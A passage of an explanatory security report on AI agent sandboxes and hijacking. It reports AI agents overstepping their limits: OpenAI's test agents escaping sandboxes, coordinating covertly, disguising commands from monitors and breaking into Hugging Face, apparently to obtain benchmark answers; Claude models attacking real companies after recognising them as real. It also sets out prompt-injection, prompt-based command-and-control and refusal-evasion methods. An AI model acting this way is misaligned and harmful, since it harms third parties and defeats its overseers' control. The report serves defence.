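Scheduled tasks make this worse because they run even when the user's computer is off and nobody is watching. Anthropic advises users to check the results after each run and to keep sensitive files and consequential actions out of these tasks. A user who suspects a hijack should pause scheduled tasks first, then check saved files and memory, because deleting one conversation may leave all of these in place.

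### Clipboard sharing

Remote-desktop programs and VM tools often connect the clipboards of the host and guest, so that the user can copy in one and paste in the other, but their defaults differ. Windows Sandbox, a disposable Windows desktop included with professional editions of Windows, shares the clipboard in both directions unless the user turns this off in a configuration file. Microsoft's Remote Desktop program has also long shared it by default. VirtualBox, a VM program, leaves sharing off by default and lets the user allow it in either direction or both.

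A user who copies a password from a password manager on the host may expose it to every program in the guest that can read the clipboard, even if the user never pastes it there. A hijacked agent with a shell could check the clipboard every second and collect whatever the user copied during the session, including text unrelated to the agent's task.

In the other direction, the attacker can change what the user pastes on the host. If the user copies a supplier's bank account number from the agent's desktop, a program in the guest can replace it with the attacker's number before the user pastes it into a payment form. Some tools also pass files, so a user can copy an infected document out of the sandbox.

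Flaws in the sharing software add to this. In 2019, Check Point showed that when a user of Microsoft's Remote Desktop program pasted files copied from a hostile remote machine, that machine could add its own files and place them elsewhere on the user's computer, such as in a folder whose programs start automatically. Microsoft has since patched the flaw. The research concerned remote machines in general and predates computer-use agents.

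None of the agent hijacks described so far crossed a sandbox boundary through a shared clipboard. The closest is Rehberger's 2025 "AI ClickFix" demonstration against Claude's computer use, in which a web page led the agent to paste a command into a terminal. The agent pasted it within its own environment, so nothing passed to the user's computer. A shared folder is usually a better route for an attacker because it can hold many files and doesn't depend on the user copying something at the right moment.

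An owner who closes the other routes can easily overlook the clipboard. A VM with no network and no shared folders can still receive the user's passwords and send back altered text if it shares its clipboard both ways. Without a network, the attacker would have difficulty collecting the passwords, but replacing an account number on the clipboard would still work. Most computer-use agents receive their tasks through a chat window and do not need the host's clipboard, so the owner can usually turn sharing off and lose little beyond the ability to copy a result out of the agent's desktop.

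## The hijacked machine used to attack others: the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Attackers can use a sandbox with a network connection to attack other people, even if the sandbox holds nothing worth stealing. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and ran the attack from a stranger's sandbox.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own and had not been hijacked. They did so during a test of their hacking skills, without being told to. The intrusion still shows what an attacker could do with somebody else's sandbox, and Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators have all published accounts of it.

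### What an empty sandbox offers an attacker

| What the attacker gets | What they can do with it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Mine cryptocurrency or guess passwords | The account holder, through the bill |
| A network address | Scan and attack other machines, or relay traffic to hide where it comes from | The targets, and the account holder who receives the complaints |
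| A place to stage an attack | Keep tools and stolen data away from the attacker's own machines | The people whose data passes through |
| A paid model account | Use an AI model at the owner's expense and in the owner's name | The account holder |
| One more machine in a botnet, a group of machines under one controller | Flood a website with traffic, or split a large attack into many small parts | The targets |

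Websites, mail services and firewalls often judge a connection by its IP address and block addresses with a record of abuse. An attacker who relays traffic through a hijacked machine is judged by that machine's record. A home IP address passes many checks that stop traffic from data centres. Traffic from a large cloud provider looks less like a person's, but many firms can't block the provider because they depend on services that run there.

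The cost of stolen computing power depends mostly on how long the theft lasts and how many machines the attacker uses. Suppose a firm's agent runs on a rented machine that costs $0.40 an hour. If an attacker mines cryptocurrency on it and the machine shuts down after 20 minutes, the firm loses about 13 cents. If the mining goes unnoticed for 30 days, the firm loses $288. If the sandbox holds a credential that can start other machines, the attacker could run 500 of them, which would cost the firm $4,800 a day.

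Even if a credential proxy keeps the model key out of the sandbox, the provider attributes the attacker's requests to the owner, including any that break the provider's rules.

### How OpenAI's agents reached the internet

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, and the agents could install software only through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran inside its research network.

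By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the package service to get online. On 8 July they reached the public internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service. The next day another agent gained administrator rights on the VM around its sandbox and tried to go online, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. It then got out through the package service. OpenAI's boundary failed at the one service the agents were allowed to use, as Cowork's had at Anthropic's address, but escaping OpenAI's required a software flaw.

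Agents in separate sandboxes also used the package service to exchange messages, much as Check Point did with ChatGPT's containers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

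Many of these agents had probably been given impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. Hugging Face believes the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions, whereas METR thinks they did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

### A stranger's container as the base

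The agents worked from a container at Modal, the sandbox company whose guide covers Anthropic's demonstration. A Modal customer had used it to put an application for CyberGym, another security benchmark, on the internet. In a statement to Reuters that Willison quotes, Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the customer's endpoint required no login, so anyone on the internet could run code there.

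OpenAI's agents first did so on 9 July and soon had administrator rights inside the container. In the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face describes the container as the "control, staging, and egress base" for the entire campaign. The agents used it to contact other services with leaked credentials, forward traffic and publish results where other agents could collect them.

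They also used an account on a storage platform, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", after finding its login details in a public archive. From 9 to 13 July they stored stolen credentials and attack tools there.

The container initially had no direct network path to Hugging Face's internal systems. The agents then stole credentials for the company's VPN, the private network that staff use to reach those systems, and enrolled the container in it. This made a sandbox rented by a stranger part of Hugging Face's internal network and let the agents get around network restrictions that protected the company's source code.

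Bubna said nobody had compromised Modal's platform or isolation, and OpenAI's account matches this. The isolation therefore protected Modal's own machines and its other customers, but not Hugging Face, because the container could connect to the internet.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for almost four and a half days. The record exists only because Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the container while fighting the intrusion.

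### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

The agents got in on 11 July by publishing datasets that Hugging Face's servers processed automatically. They spent about two and a half days inside, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a route.

| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents reached |
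|---|---|
| Programs that process datasets | Ran their own commands on 41 of them |
| Clusters, groups of servers managed as one | Administrator-level access to one, and a program with wide powers over its host in another |
| Credentials | Keys for cloud accounts, databases, the VPN, code repositories and the staff messaging system |
| Source code | Downloaded four private repositories and changed one, though the change never reached the live product |
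| Customer content | Five datasets that appear related to the benchmarks |
| Customer records | Data about searches on the dataset server |
| Public models, datasets and published software | No tampering found |

The agents went from one dataset program to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They collected some of their credentials from the cloud metadata endpoint, which also exposed the roles in Amazon's AgentCore.

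They took limited customer data compared with what they could access. An attacker who wanted to make money could have used the same access to copy far more private data, or to plant malicious code in models that other people download. Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents four days later, while investigating an alert about a separate attack by its agents on OpenAI's systems.

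### Anthropic's test machines that were left online

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. The test instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open, so Claude didn't have to escape.

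In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company it was supposed to attack. It found a real company with a matching web address and broke into it instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 outside systems. One was a scanner that a security company uses to check new packages for malware. Claude obtained the company's credentials through the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems.

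An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. Claude mostly used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords and opening pages that required no login, so a human attacker with a hijacked sandbox could probably have done much the same.

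Both companies argue that their released products are safer than these tests suggest. Anthropic writes that its standard safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the benchmark more than 100-fold. These measures make an ordinary agent less likely to attack strangers on its own, but they offer less protection against a hijack, because an attacker who installs a program on the agent's machine, as Rehberger did in 2024, no longer needs the model's cooperation.

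### Agent Commander and botnets made of agents

In a botnet, a malicious program on each machine normally contacts a command-and-control server for orders. Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi, published a demonstration on 16 March 2026 in which a hijacked agent replaces that program. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* calls the method prompt-based command and control. The attacker writes orders in ordinary language, and the hijacked agents carry them out.

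According to a summary on daily.dev, the hijack starts with a prompt injection in an email, document or website. The injection alters a settings file so that the agent regularly checks for new tasks, even after the original session ends. The summary lists OpenClaw, an agent people run on their own computers, among the targets. The tasks included taking screenshots, collecting information about the machine and sending out data.

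This method may leave no malicious program for security software to find, only a few sentences in a settings file. But every order passes through the model, which can refuse it, and through the model provider's servers, where the provider could detect it and close the account. An attacker might therefore use the agent only to install a conventional malicious program, which has neither problem once it is running.

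It is unconfirmed whether criminals have hijacked somebody else's agent machine through a prompt injection or a malicious add-on and used it for cryptocurrency mining, relaying traffic, scanning or botnet work. Such cases would be hard to recognise, because a mining program on a cloud machine looks the same whether the attacker got in through a web page the agent read or through a weak password. The malicious npm packages of 2025 were similar in that they had agents on developers' computers search for secrets, but their purpose was theft.

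Criminals do use agents to run botnets. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes a case that the security company TrendAI investigated. In more than 200 sessions between 19 March and 21 April 2026, a man calling himself "bandcampro" used Google's command-line agent to help him control eight computers in a dental clinic and get into its patient database. He had told the agent that he was an authorised penetration tester. He used his own agent to control hijacked computers, which is the reverse of what Rehberger demonstrated.

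### Who bears the harm

Most of the harm in July fell on people unconnected to the test. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. The Modal customer lost control of a container, and Modal had to explain publicly that its isolation had held. The security company whose scanner ran Claude's package was only checking new software for malware.

Responsibility is harder to assign. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Record expected questions about liability to follow. Bruce Schneier asked on his blog why OpenAI wasn't facing charges under the main US law against computer intrusion. Someone whose agent was hijacked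 would probably have a better defence than OpenAI, because the intent was the attacker's. But the victim's logs would still record the attack as coming from that person's machine, and the person would have to show that someone else controlled it.

The owner of an empty sandbox therefore has little reason to restrict it. An open network connection makes the agent more useful to the owner, while most of the damage from a hijacking harms other people. The owner risks a larger bill, a blocked IP address and a suspended account. Sandbox providers have a stronger incentive because abuse of one customer's sandbox can damage the reputation of IP addresses that all their customers share. They can also set limits for every customer at once.

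### Limits that make a machine less useful for attacks

| Limit | Mining | Scanning and attacks | Relaying and staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress rules | Block the connection a miner needs to get work and deliver results | Block targets that are not on the list | Block unlisted sites, but not permitted sites that accept uploads |
| Rate limits | Cap the bill | Stop fast scans but miss slow, careful attacks | Little effect |
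| Short lifetimes | Reduce the loss to minutes of computing | Interrupt the attack until the attacker finds another machine | Remove tools stored on the machine, but not copies elsewhere |

Egress rules would have prevented all three of Anthropic's incidents, since the tests were never supposed to use the internet. If the Modal container's owner had allowed only the connections the benchmark required, the container would also have been almost useless as a base. Requiring a login would have been simpler and might have kept the agents out.

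A domain allowlist is weaker against an attacker who can send commands through a listed site. The agents in the July attack controlled Hugging Face's hijacked servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. The servers collected commands from the dataset and uploaded the results to it. An allowlist for AI development could easily include Hugging Face, and it would then have let this traffic through.

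**Rate limits** cap how fast a machine can act, for example how many new addresses it contacts per minute. A low cap would probably have slowed or stopped the scan of 9,000 targets. It would have helped less against the Hugging Face attack, because an average of one action every 22 seconds is not much traffic for a cloud machine. The agents were surely busier at some hours, though.

**Short lifetimes** work best against an attacker who has only one machine. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", and its later timeline identifies a single outside sandbox as the base for the whole attack. Deleting that sandbox every hour would have disrupted the attack, but the agents kept credentials and tools in the Organization 1 account and exchanged others through OpenAI's package service. They could have loaded those copies into a fresh container as long as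 the endpoint stayed open.

After the attack, OpenAI moved all of the affected research workloads into micro-VMs, at first blocked their outbound traffic entirely, and removed the package service. It has since added a second layer of network controls outside the sandbox, so that a hijacked machine can't give itself outbound access. These measures slowed research. Few owners of ordinary agents could accept a complete block, because the agents need websites to do their work.

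Targets can also limit the damage. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that exposed service credentials enabled most of the attack once the agents could run code at Hugging Face. It recommends narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and monitoring of the accounts that programs use.

### Why security software on the host can't see into a VM

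Security software looks for signs of an attack in the requests programs make to the computer's kernel. Programs inside a VM make these requests to the VM's own kernel, so security software on the host doesn't receive them. On the host, the VM appears as one program that uses processor time, changes a large disk file and sends mostly encrypted traffic.

| Where the agent runs | What security software on the user's computer can see |
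|---|---|
| Container on a Linux computer | The agent's programs and connections, because the container shares the host's kernel |
| Container on a Mac or Windows PC | Usually only the VM in which Docker runs its containers |
| VM or micro-VM on the user's computer | One program, one disk file, and the amount and destinations of its traffic |
| Cloud desktop | Only the connection that displays the desktop |

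A VM therefore protects the host better than a container, but it also hides an attacker better. A cryptocurrency miner would make the VM look busy, which is normal when an agent is working. A slow scan of other people's servers might not stand out.

The owner can install security software inside the VM, but an attacker with administrator rights there may be able to switch it off. Monitoring traffic from outside the VM is safer. A firewall on the host or at the provider can record every destination and flag a machine that normally contacts five sites but suddenly contacts thousands. It usually can't read encrypted traffic, so it would have revealed little about the commands that passed through Hugging Face's public dataset.

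Transcripts of the agent loop show the model's tool calls. Anthropic found all three of its incidents by reading such transcripts, months after the first one happened. Transcripts don't cover what an installed program does later, and agents can tamper with them. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its own monitors use.

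Someone also has to act on the warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged agents probing its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the package service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed security tests on 7 July, a day before agents got online again. OpenAI estimates that its current system, which monitors the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

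Hugging Face detected the attack with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. When its staff then tried to analyse the agents' logs with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

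## Agents run on users' own computers: OpenClaw and Claude's computer use

OpenAI's test agents had to get out of a sandbox before they could attack Hugging Face, but many personal agents run without one, on the computer where their user keeps documents and logs in to accounts. An attacker who hijacks such an agent has no sandbox to escape. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, often runs this way, and so does the feature of Anthropic's desktop app that lets Claude operate the user's screen.

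### What OpenClaw reaches on a normal installation

OpenClaw appeared in late 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Its main program, the Gateway, runs continuously on the user's computer or on a server. It connects a language model to the shell, the file system, online services and messaging apps, and the user gives it tasks by chat message. Snyk's *Escaping the Agent* (2026) lists clearing an inbox, sending mail and managing a calendar among OpenClaw's typical tasks.

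OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that the agent can run any shell command, read and write files, and message anyone on any channel it can access. By default, it runs commands on the host without asking for approval. The developers call this an intentional choice for a single trusted user, and they take no action on reports of prompt injection unless the injection also bypasses a policy, a login or the sandbox.

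A hijacked agent therefore has the rights of the user account that started the Gateway. On a personal laptop, those rights usually cover the user's documents, SSH keys, cloud credentials and browser cookies. The attacker can also contact any device on the home network that accepts connections from the laptop.

OpenClaw has a sandbox, but its *Configuration — agent sandboxing* lists it as off by default. If the user turns it on, the agent's commands and file tools run in a container with no network, a read-only system and none of the administrative powers a container can hold. The agent works in a separate folder instead of its normal one. By default, OpenClaw also refuses to mount Docker's control socket or the folders where SSH keys and cloud credentials are usually stored. Attackers escaped from DarkMoon and PentAGI through the Docker socket, so these are good defaults for people who use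 the sandbox.

Even then, some of the agent stays outside:

- **The main conversation.** In the mode called "non-main", OpenClaw sandboxes group chats and leaves the user's own main conversation on the host. The short sample configuration in OpenClaw's guide to sandboxing uses this mode. A user who copies it and then asks the agent to summarise a hostile web page in the main chat has no sandbox around that task.
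- **Elevated commands.** Users can permit some commands to run outside the sandbox.
- **The Gateway.** It always runs on the host, and plugins (extensions that load into the Gateway itself) run there with it.

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on OpenClaw and two variants of it, using five models to run the agents. Malicious plugins succeeded every time, with every model, on the platforms without extra hardening. The researchers also cite a count of more than 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, the public registry from which OpenClaw users download skills.

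### What OpenClaw and Microsoft advise

OpenClaw's developers tell users to decide who may message the agent, then where it may act, and to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model. They recommend separate Gateways for people who don't trust each other, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. This separates users from one another, but someone who lives alone with one laptop could follow the advice and still run the agent on that laptop.

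Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (19 February 2026) describes the software as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and as unsuitable for a standard personal or work computer. Microsoft advises firms that want to evaluate it to use a dedicated VM or a separate physical machine, create accounts and tokens only for the agent, and give it only non-sensitive data. They should also check the agent's saved instructions regularly and expect to rebuild the machine. Microsoft notes that a backup of the agent's workspace folder leaves out its credentials, while a backup of the whole OpenClaw folder includes them. Restoring the larger backup after a theft may bring stolen tokens back into use.

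Microsoft adds that for most organisations, the right decision may be not to run OpenClaw at all. The security company Sophos takes a similar view in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, accepting the software only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, is less strict, but warns in a case study that OpenClaw's built-in controls are limited and users have to set up protections themselves.

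### How many people run it, and how many without a sandbox

There seems to be no reliable count of OpenClaw's users. Claw Times, summarising a VentureBeat article, repeats an unconfirmed figure of 500,000 instances. The better figures count instances exposed to the internet, where an outsider can contact the Gateway.

| When | Who scanned | Exposed instances |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, at the peak | SecurityScorecard | 135,000 |
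| 31 March 2026 | Censys | 63,070 |
| May 2026 | Shodan | Over 65,000 |
| May 2026 | ZoomEye | Over 180,000 |

The May figures come from Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*, and the earlier ones from longform.social, whose author is unverified. The scans overlap, so their counts can't be added together. They also use different methods, and the two May counts differ almost threefold, so the table can't show whether exposure rose or fell during the spring.

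An exposed Gateway may still require a login. It is less likely to be on a laptop, because home routers normally block outside connections. The scans therefore probably miss most people who run OpenClaw on their everyday computer, although a hostile email or web page can hijack their agent just as well.

The share of users who run OpenClaw without its sandbox is unknown. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* describes "many" of the 135,000 exposed instances as having disabled safeguards but gives no number. The sandbox is off by default, so most installations probably run without it, but that is a guess about users' behaviour.

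### Claude on the real desktop

On 24 March 2026, Anthropic began letting Claude operate users' own computers, and it added Windows support on 3 April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). Subscribers to individual plans can turn the feature on in the desktop app, for Cowork or Claude Code. Claude uses a direct connection to a service if one exists, otherwise a browser, and controls the screen only when neither works.

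Cowork's VM does not cover computer use. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* tells users that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". Running Cowork in the cloud took Claude's code off the Macs that SharedRoot had endangered, but *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists computer use among the features that still work through the desktop app on the user's machine. Anthropic's 2025 developer documentation, by contrast, stated that computer use "requires a sandboxed computing environment".

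On the user's desktop, Anthropic relies on permissions for each application:

| Safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Claude asks before it uses an application for the first time in a session | Everything inside the approved application |
| Investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps are off limits by default | Other sensitive apps, unless the user blocks them |
| Apps that give access to a shell, files or system settings carry a warning | The same access, if the user approves anyway |
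| Anthropic scans for signs of prompt injection | Attacks that the scan misses |

A single approval can give Claude access to a mail program holding ten years of messages, or to a terminal window, where a hijacked Claude would have much the same powers as OpenClaw. Claude's screenshots can also include private information on the screen, so Anthropic advises closing sensitive files first. It advises against giving Claude access to banking, healthcare or government apps, and against using the feature for legal documents or other people's personal data.

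Anthropic notes that if Claude clicks a link in an approved mail program, the link can open in Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. A hijacked Claude could perhaps send data out this way by writing stolen text into a web address and clicking it, though this is an inference from Anthropic's description and no published test covers it.

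On newer Macs, Claude works in background windows by default while the user does something else. This is more convenient, but it also makes the user less likely to notice a hijack and press stop.

### Why people run agents where the advice says not to

| Explanation | What someone has measured | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The agent needs the user's files and logins to be useful | Nothing | How many people would accept an agent without them |
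| A separate machine costs money and effort | Nothing | Whether a cheaper or easier one would change behaviour |
| Users tire of approval prompts | Approval rates, and the effect of a sandbox on the number of prompts | That tiredness leads people to skip isolation |
| Vendors ship products that run locally | The defaults themselves | How many people choose local use and how many simply accept it |
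| Users misjudge what a sandbox covers | Nothing | How common the mistake is |

The most convincing explanation for running agents on users' own computers is that their files and logins are there, though no figures support it. Microsoft's advice to use only non-sensitive data would rule out clearing one's own inbox, which is one of the main reasons to install a personal agent. The VentureBeat article that Claw Times summarises describes a criminal selling access to a chief executive's computer. The listing advertised the executive's conversations with OpenClaw, including details about family and finances, along with the company's production database and keys to a trading account. These claims are unconfirmed. An agent on an empty machine would not have attracted such an offer, but the executive would presumably have found it much less useful.

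In *Microsoft Says Don't Run OpenClaw on Your Workstation*, Dar Fazulyanov argues that a dedicated VM for every agent "isn't practical for most teams". He gives no cost figures, and he sells a security product for OpenClaw, so he gains if readers agree. Money is probably a smaller obstacle than effort, since VM programs such as VirtualBox are free and many people own an old laptop they could use instead. Users have to create accounts for the agent and move files back and forth, and this work recurs with every new task.

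**Approval prompts.** Anthropic's data comes only from Claude Code, whose users are mostly developers. Anthropic reports that they approved 93% of prompts and paid less attention as the prompts piled up. Experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupted Claude more often while it worked. The 93% rate isn't enough to conclude that users were careless, because most requests may well have been harmless. Anthropic hasn't published the share of harmful requests that users approve, which would be a direct measure.

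Anthropic then added a sandbox in which Claude could work without asking for permission, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. Tiredness from answering prompts is therefore a reason to use a sandbox, and it makes prompts a poor substitute for isolation on a machine full of secrets. It can't explain why people run OpenClaw without a sandbox, since OpenClaw doesn't prompt by default.

Permission prompts can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user agreed. In one, Claude Code ran a hook from a downloaded project's settings file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by postponing such steps until the user has answered. According to TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* (2026), an attacker could also switch on automatic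 approval in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, by planting a settings file.

Vendors chose OpenClaw's defaults and chose to run Claude's computer use on the real desktop, and tutorials reinforce these choices. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* requires a machine that stays on and suggests a laptop. How much defaults affect users is still conjecture, but Cowork suggests the effect could be large. In Anthropic's newer interface, new Cowork tasks run in the cloud with no option to run them locally, so users don't need to read advice about VMs.

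**Misunderstanding.** Bitsight's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* argues that most users click through OpenClaw's installer, including its explicit warnings, without understanding what they are setting up. This is the security company's impression, not a survey result, but the products are easy to misunderstand. A user who knows that Cowork has a VM could reasonably but wrongly assume that the VM also contains Claude's mouse clicks. A Claude Code user can turn on the sandbox and still run without it, because if the sandbox fails to start, the program by default shows a warning and continues.

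### Anthropic's exercise: 24 of 25 runs

A local agent can leak credentials without any hostile web page. In a February 2026 exercise by Anthropic, Claude Code sent out an employee's Amazon cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The malicious prompt reached the employee in an email that looked like ordinary collaboration and asked for help running it.

With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. Every run also used the same carefully written prompt, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary phishing would succeed.

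Anthropic writes that a human contractor who received the same script would have done the same thing. The company says that limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft. Claude Code's standard sandbox denies network access by default and confines changes to the project folder, but it lets Claude read files across the computer. The credentials would have stayed readable, leaving only the network rule to prevent the theft. If Claude had then asked to contact the new address, the employee, who thought the task was legitimate, might have approved. To stop this attack, a firm needs a rule the user can't waive or a machine without the credentials.

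The prompt could have caused more trouble when staff discussed it in Slack, the company's chat system, because some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack. After somebody pointed this out, the team added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the instructions.

### NemoClaw: a sandbox that followed its rules

NVIDIA built NemoClaw to make OpenClaw safer. It runs the agent in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software, whose network rules are stricter than an ordinary allowlist because they specify which programs can contact each permitted site. For example, the program that handles Git can contact GitHub, but another program can't.

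Noy Pearl's *Thinking Outside The Box* (2026) describes two attacks on an early version. Pearl works for Lasso, which sells protection for AI systems. In one, a user asked the agent to build a tool for tracking cryptocurrency prices, and the agent downloaded a malicious project from GitHub. Installing it ran a hidden script that used the permitted Git programs to post OpenClaw's settings file to a project Pearl controlled. The file held the agent's credentials and API keys in plain text.

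OpenClaw refused to run the first version of Pearl's script because it contained a readable access token. After Pearl disguised the token, OpenClaw ran the script and only then recognised it as malicious. Rehberger had met the same obstacle when he stole files from Claude's code sandbox, and he also got past it by changing the text.

In the other attack, an npm package installed a script that ran on a schedule. The script tried different programs with each permitted site until it found a combination that worked, then used it to send out the last 30 lines of the agent's command history. It also added an instruction to SOUL.md, the file of behavior guidelines that OpenClaw reads at the start of every session. Deleting the package would not have removed the script or the instruction.

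Pearl reports no access to the host in either attack. Pearl told TechTalks that on an unsandboxed laptop, the same chain would have given the attacker SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser cookies and access to any local service the computer can contact. The sandbox therefore limited the theft to what the agent had been given, which included several valuable keys.

NVIDIA told Lasso that the attacks were outside the scope of its disclosure programme and that NemoClaw exists to limit the impact of such cases. Pearl disagrees that it limited the impact. Both have a point, because NemoClaw protected the computer but its sandbox did not guarantee the safety of API keys. Pearl also had to change four settings to make the tests work, including one to allow the address of OpenAI's service. Most users of the early version would have needed similar changes, and later versions resolved three of these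 gaps.

NVIDIA's online answer *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* (June 2026) describes a tighter NemoClaw setup that prevents changes to the agent's settings folder and removes some network tools. This should make it harder for an attacker to plant settings, but it wouldn't stop a script from reading a key and posting it through GitHub.

Pearl proposes a check at the point where data leaves the sandbox. Software would track which sensitive files the agent had read and block their contents from going to unfamiliar servers. In unclear cases, a second model would compare the outgoing data with the user's original request. Internal actions would go unchecked, because a user can restore an altered file but can't recall a leaked key. This focus makes sense, but Lasso has published no results for the proposal in the cases described here,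 and the second model can make mistakes. It would have approved the upload in Anthropic's exercise if it had judged by the user's prompt alone.

The benchmark by Niu and colleagues suggests that an agent's vulnerability depends heavily on its model and platform. Its 406 tasks include malicious skills, tampered memory and hidden instructions in documents, and an attack succeeds if planted credentials turn up somewhere they shouldn't, such as a message or a log. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded up to 70% of the time. The rate fell to 22% on SeClaw, a variant of OpenClaw with added defences, partly because SeClaw leaves out features that attackers use. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate stayed near 22% on every platform, including NemoClaw. Newer models may do better, but a sandbox that permits the agent's normal channels does little to stop leaks through them.

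### Claw Chain: flaws in the sandbox itself

Pearl's attacks needed no software flaw. The data-security company Cyera found four flaws in OpenClaw and named them Claw Chain. Two were in the code that connects OpenClaw to OpenShell, one of the sandboxes users can choose instead of Docker.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | Write files outside the sandbox's folder | 9.6 |
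| CVE-2026-44115 | Read keys from environment variables through a command that OpenClaw had approved | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-44118 | Gain the owner's control over the Gateway | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-44113 | Read files outside the sandbox's folder | 7.7 |

Both file flaws relied on the same kind of timing gap reported in Docker Sandboxes. An attacker could swap in a symbolic link after OpenClaw checked a file's location but before it opened the file. The fix ties the check to the file OpenClaw has opened.

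In CVE-2026-44118, OpenClaw checked that a program was logged in but accepted the program's own claim about whether it acted for the owner. A hijacked agent's program could claim to be the owner and then change security settings or schedule tasks. The flaw resembled the one in AIRecon, whose orchestrator took orders from anyone who could contact it.

Cyera writes that an attacker could exploit three of the flaws by running code in the OpenShell sandbox. The flaw that exposes environment variables applies only where users have limited the agent to a list of approved commands. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) gives each file flaw a second, lower score of 6.3, so the headline score of 9.6 may overstate the danger.

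Cyera reported the flaws on 22 April 2026, and OpenClaw's maintainers published fixes the next day. The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* lists 2026.4.22 as the repaired version. The file flaws affected only people who had set up a sandbox. The sandbox did not make them worse off, because an attacker on an ordinary installation can read and write the user's files without exploiting any flaw. But sandbox users had to install the update to get the protection they thought they already had.

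### A spare computer, a second account or a sandbox

Suppose a freelance designer runs OpenClaw on her laptop. The laptop holds her clients' files and an SSH key for their websites, and her browser is logged in to her bank. She has connected the agent to her mailbox so it can sort enquiries. One enquiry contains a prompt injection, and the agent follows it.

| Set-up | Client files and SSH key | Bank session | Mailbox | Devices on her home network |
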